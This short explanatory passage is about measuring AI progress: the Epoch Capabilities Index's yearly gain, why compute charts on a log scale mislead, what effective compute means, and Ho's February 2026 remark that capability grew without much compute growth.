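The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year, which is about 6 points for each doubling of compute at compute's long-run growth rate. People confuse growth in compute with growth in ability partly because the two charts look alike. Both show a straight line, but compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis and the index on an ordinary one, so only compute is doubling at a steady rate.

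Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra compute. If a developer uses five times as much compute as last year, and new methods need only a tenth as much for the same result, effective compute has grown 50-fold. This means that last year's methods would have needed 50 times last year's compute to produce the new model, not that the model is 50 times as capable.

Training compute is also an unreliable measure of progress over short periods. Ho observed in February 2026 that AI had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause.
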